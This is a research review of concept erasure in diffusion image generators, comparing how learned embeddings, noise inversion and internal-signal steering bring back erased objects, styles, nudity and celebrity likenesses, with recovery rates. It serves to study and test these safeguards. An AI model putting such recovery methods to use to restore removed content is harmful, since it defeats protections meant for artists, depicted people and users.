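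## Does bringing a concept back show that it was never removed? Tests from 2023 to 2026

Han and colleagues, like Pham and colleagues before them, treat recovery as evidence that erasure hides a concept without removing it. The tester changes only the input, not the erased model's weights. If the model then draws the concept, they reason, the weights must already have held the ability to draw it, and erasure only cut the link between the name and the picture. Pham and colleagues write that the concepts "still persist, albeit remapped to new embeddings".

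Recovering a concept may not show that the model kept it, because the search fits the embedding to pictures of the concept, and the embedding therefore carries information about what they show. In Stable Diffusion v1.4 the embedding has 768 numbers, enough to hold a good deal of detail. Gal and colleagues designed Textual Inversion to make a model draw things it had never seen, such as one particular teapot. Similarly, a model that had lost the concept of a parachute might still draw one if the input described a fabric dome with cords hanging from it. Recovery would then show only that the model can follow a detailed description, as any good image generator can.

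Transferring the embedding addresses part of this objection. Han and colleagues never ran their search on the erased model, so their embedding can't depend on quirks of its edited weights. But they fit the embedding to pictures of the concept, so it carries information about the concept into every model it is used with.

### Two small controls

Pham and colleagues tested whether Textual Inversion can produce concepts that a model never learned. They trained two diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and left the zeros out of one model's training data. Textual Inversion reproduced zeros less well on that model than on the other. They also tried four film characters on Stable Diffusion v1.4. A search of LAION-5B, the web collection that the model's training data came from, found many copies of pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, but few or none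 of Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. Textual Inversion worked much worse for the two rare characters.

Both results give limited support to the inference that a recoverable concept was never removed. Pham and colleagues show example images but no recovery rates, so a reader can't tell how large the difference is. A model trained on nine digits has little from which to assemble a tenth, but Stable Diffusion has learned from billions of pictures and can combine their parts, so the digit result may not apply to it. The film characters also differ in more than how often they appear online. An elaborate costume may be hard to capture in one embedding regardless of what the model has seen.

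A decisive control would be a full-size generator trained without images of a given concept, such as parachutes. If the same search produced parachutes in 10% of that generator's images, a rate of 94% on an erased model would be strong evidence that the erased model had retained the concept. If it produced them in 80%, the 94% would be weak evidence. This control would be expensive because it needs a full training run.

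As further evidence, Pham and colleagues took embeddings for Van Gogh's style that they had learned on erased models and put them into the original model, which also painted in that style. The embeddings therefore don't just exploit damage from the erasure. But the original and erased models share most of their weights, so they would probably respond the same way to an input that described swirling brushwork and strong color. We would expect this result whether the concept had survived or the embedding had supplied it.

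### What the erasure methods promised

Whether recovering a concept refutes an erasure method also depends on what the method's developers claimed. Pham and colleagues quote the ESD project's promise "to permanently remove" concepts from a model's weights. Recovering a concept without changing the weights counts directly against that promise, to the extent that the learned embedding did not supply the concept itself. FMN's developers promised only to separate prompts from visual content, so recovering a concept with a learned embedding shows that FMN failed only if the embedding counts as a prompt.

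Breaking the link between a concept's name and its image may be enough for a company whose service accepts only text prompts. But an artist who wants a style taken out of a downloadable model needs the style itself removed, because anyone with the weights can try other inputs.

### Avoidance and destruction

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these two outcomes apart, calling them "guidance-based avoidance" and "destruction-based removal". In avoidance, the prompt no longer steers the model toward a concept it could still draw, while in removal, the model becomes less likely to draw the concept under any input. The team included Gandikota, who led the work on ESD and UCE, and Pham, who led the work on Concept Inversion.

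They erased ten objects and three painters' styles, one at a time, with seven methods, including UCE, STEREO and the two versions of ESD. Of the other three, RECE repeats edits like UCE's to block embeddings that would bring the concept back. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent directly maximizes the training loss, which Han and colleagues avoided doing in their own search.

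The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the object. For the fourth column, the original model runs the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model runs the rest. The last column shows how often the erased model still drew other objects when prompted for them by name.

| Method | Erased object, by name | Learned embedding | Picture begun by the original model | Other objects, by name |
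|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

When the prompt contains only the object's name, all seven methods look almost equally successful at erasing it. The original model drew the requested object in 78% of images. With a learned embedding, UCE and ESD-x recovered most of that rate, while ESD-u, which does not change the cross-attention layers, drew the object about half as often.

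The methods that resisted best also did the most damage to the drawing of other objects. Models edited with gradient ascent or STEREO drew those objects only about 52% of the time, compared with 75% for UCE. Pham and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2023, when the few models on which Concept Inversion failed often produced poor images for unrelated prompts too. General damage may therefore explain some of the resistance, but it can't explain all of it. If gradient ascent had weakened every object equally, its recovery rate would be about 50%, down from UCE's 71% in the same proportion as the fall from 75% to 52%. The measured rate was 0.6%. Damage could still be much heavier near the erased concept, as Lu and colleagues suspect.

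STEREO and gradient ascent did about the same amount of general damage, with almost equal scores on other objects. But when given half-finished pictures, the STEREO models completed the erased object in 21.2% of images and the gradient ascent models in 3.2%. A half-finished picture carries information about the object, as an embedding does, but both sets of models were given the same kind of picture. STEREO therefore seems to have left more of the concept in place, even though its defense against embeddings was strong.

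Lu and colleagues also had the models fill in a masked square at the center of a picture. The classifier's scores from this test are weak evidence, because the mask covers only about a fifth of the picture and the classifier scored the whole picture. Even gradient ascent scored 61.7%. Judged by eye, Task Vector models could restore a recognizable *Starry Night*, while STEREO and gradient ascent produced little that made sense.

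One of their tests gives the model almost no information about the concept. It uses an ordinary prompt and adds extra random noise after each denoising step, which pushes generation further from its usual path. This brought the object back in 30.7% of images for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u and 21.9% for UCE, compared with 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO. The rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers generated 24 images for each prompt and kept the one that best matched the concept. But random noise contains no information about what a church or a tench looks like, so for ESD and UCE this is better evidence of retention than the much higher rates from learned embeddings.

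### An independent test of transfer

Weng and colleagues provide a separate check on the claim that embeddings transfer. Their plain-transfer rates for ESD and UCE come from a larger test on ten everyday classes. That test also covered other kinds of input and a third erasure method, Receler, which trains small modules added to the model to erase a concept while a second process searches for prompts that bring it back. The figures are the percentage of images in which an object detector found the concept.

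| Input to the erased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Same, with slightly altered example images | 74.0 | 54.2 | little change |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |

Plain transfer produced the concept only 15 to 17 percentage points more often than prompting with the concept's name for ESD and UCE, and no more often for Receler. The name alone had produced the concept in about a quarter of ESD's images, so these erasures were already incomplete.

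The rates rose sharply when Weng and colleagues added faint random noise to the example images before learning the embeddings. They think the noise moves the embedding away from its usual meaning, making it harder for the erasure to suppress. This fits the low-density hypothesis of Han and colleagues, in which embeddings farther from the concept's name transfer better, but Weng and colleagues did not confirm the hypothesis because they did not measure where the embeddings ended up. The noise could have helped in another way, such as by keeping the embedding from copying incidental details of one picture.

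Their benchmark does not include adversarial search, which would be a worthwhile comparison because altering the example images is far simpler than repeatedly retraining a surrogate. Receler's result shows that transfer has limits. A search on the Receler model itself still succeeded in 56% of images, so a working embedding existed, but the search on the original model did not find it.

### Tests that use no learned word

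Other researchers have left the text input unchanged and looked for a starting noise that makes the model draw the concept. A diffusion model can run so that the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. "Inversion" works backward from a picture to a noise that reproduces it.

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, inverted pictures of six concepts on models made with nine erasure methods, including ESD, UCE, FMN and CA, using each picture's caption as the prompt. The models rebuilt the pictures closely in every case, and many quite different starting noises could produce the same picture.

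They also tested whether the recovered noise was a plausible starting point, since a model normally starts from random noise. For each erased model, they measured how far the noise for the concept's pictures lay from random noise, then divided this by the same distance for ordinary photographs. A ratio near 1 means the concept is about as easy to reach as anything else, while a high ratio would suggest successful erasure. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many erased models scored close to the original model.

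This measure is weaker than it sounds. For noise z drawn from a standard normal distribution, the negative log-likelihood is

−log p(z) = ½‖z‖² + constant

How plausible a noise vector z looks depends only on its length, so a vector with a faint picture hidden in it will look plausible if its length is right. The starting noise can easily hold such a picture because it has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed image.

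Rusanovsky and colleagues considered whether inversion might be too powerful a test. They cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result. The model rebuilt the scrambled picture poorly and from less likely starting noise, which they took as a sign that the test can discriminate. The experiment shows that inversion can't reproduce every picture equally well. But it compares a natural image with a scrambled one, so it doesn't test whether the model can rebuild a natural image of something it never learned.

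*TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also removed the caption, inverting pictures with an empty prompt, and called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists. Five months later, *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) undermined that claim by showing that the same procedure could rebuild recognizable pictures of Taylor Swift with a U-Net whose weights were random. That network had learned nothing, so the likeness must have come from the starting noise.

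TINA+ tries to exclude such cases by penalizing any path where the numbers in the half-finished picture become far smaller than in normal diffusion, as they did on the untrained network. In three example pictures, this penalty degraded the untrained network's reconstructions enough that a celebrity detector no longer recognized them.

With the penalty in place, Xiang and colleagues still recovered concepts from models edited with STEREO. TINA+ restored tench in 66% of images and Van Gogh's style in 46%, compared with 2% and 4% for Concept Inversion. It restored the likenesses of three celebrities in 46% to 94% of images, while five prompt-based tests restored none. These results suggest that a model's resistance to learned embeddings is weak evidence that it will resist other inputs.

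It is harder to say whether the concept was still in the weights. An untrained network is an easy case to exclude, and the penalty again depends only on the overall size of the numbers. The results for churches are also surprisingly uniform: TINA+ scored between 90% and 94% on seven of the eight erasure methods, while UnlearnDiff ranged from 4% to 98% on the same seven. Perhaps all seven left the concept equally intact, or perhaps TINA+ mostly measures how well a trained network can rebuild any natural picture. As with Textual Inversion, testing a model trained without churches would help to decide.

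Starting noise obtained from the original model can also bring a concept back in erased models. Weng and colleagues inverted pictures on the original model and used the resulting noise in erased models with an empty prompt. The concept appeared in 57.3% of images for ESD, 95.2% for UCE and 79.0% for Receler. Receler had blocked nearly all transferred embeddings, but a noise vector can carry much more of the picture than an embedding.

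### Restoring signals inside the network

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues tested erased models by changing their internal activity. Their method, SAE-Audit, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the activity in one layer into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. They find features that respond less to the concept after erasure. Then, while the erased model generates an image, they add a fixed signal based on the original model's response.

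They applied six erasure methods to 13 concepts, which gave 67 usable pairs of method and concept. A pair counted as recovered if the signal beat a matched signal from random features by at least 20 percentage points and also passed a statistical test. By this standard they recovered 40 pairs, but very unevenly:

| Type of concept | Recovered pairs |
|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 26 of 28 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 9 of 20 |
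| Artists' styles | 5 of 19 |

All five recovered styles were versions of Seurat's, and a check on two of them suggested that the classifier was partly responding to pointillism in general. The signal never worked for Monet.

The other styles may still have been in the model. A simpler signal, the average difference between the original model's activity with and without the concept, restored styles better than the signal built from 30 features, and brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner. A style may be spread over too many features for 30 of them to restore it.

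The total of 40 is also optimistic, because it uses the better of two settings for each pair, chosen after the results were known. Alone, the settings recovered 22 and 37 pairs. In a new test on cats erased with UCE, with everything fixed in advance, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images with the signal and in none with a random signal. The difference is real but falls short of the 20-point standard.

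Shi and colleagues are more careful than most earlier researchers about whether the concept was retained. They warn that the signal carries information about the target from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Random signals rarely worked, and signals for the wrong concept did little better, so the erased model does respond to the signal's specific content. It is still unclear how much of the concept the erased model had retained.

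### Newer defenses and newer generators

Recent defenses target more than the concept's name, but even models erased with STEREO and Receler can still generate the concept from a suitable starting noise. Weng and colleagues propose IRECE, a defense that locates the concept in the half-finished picture during generation and replaces that region with fresh noise. Against inversion on the erased model with an empty prompt, it cut recovery from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. But IRECE doesn't change the weights, so anyone who can download the model can skip this step.

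Among the 2026 methods that Shi and colleagues describe, Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure steers generation away from several representations of a concept at once. SAEmnesia trains a sparse autoencoder to gather a concept into a few features, which makes the concept easier to suppress inside the network. TEA edits the text encoder, which could matter for the April 2024 test because that test relies on the original and erased models encoding an embedding in the same way.

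The evidence on transfer comes mainly from Stable Diffusion v1.4, the only generator on which Han and colleagues and Weng and colleagues tested it. Shi and colleagues ran a small trial of SAE-Audit on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer generator that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. After English springers were erased, the detector found the breed in 11 of 48 images with the signal and 8 of 48 with a random one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial did not use learned embeddings, and no published test appears to have shown whether an embedding learned on the original Flux model would restore a concept in erased versions of it.
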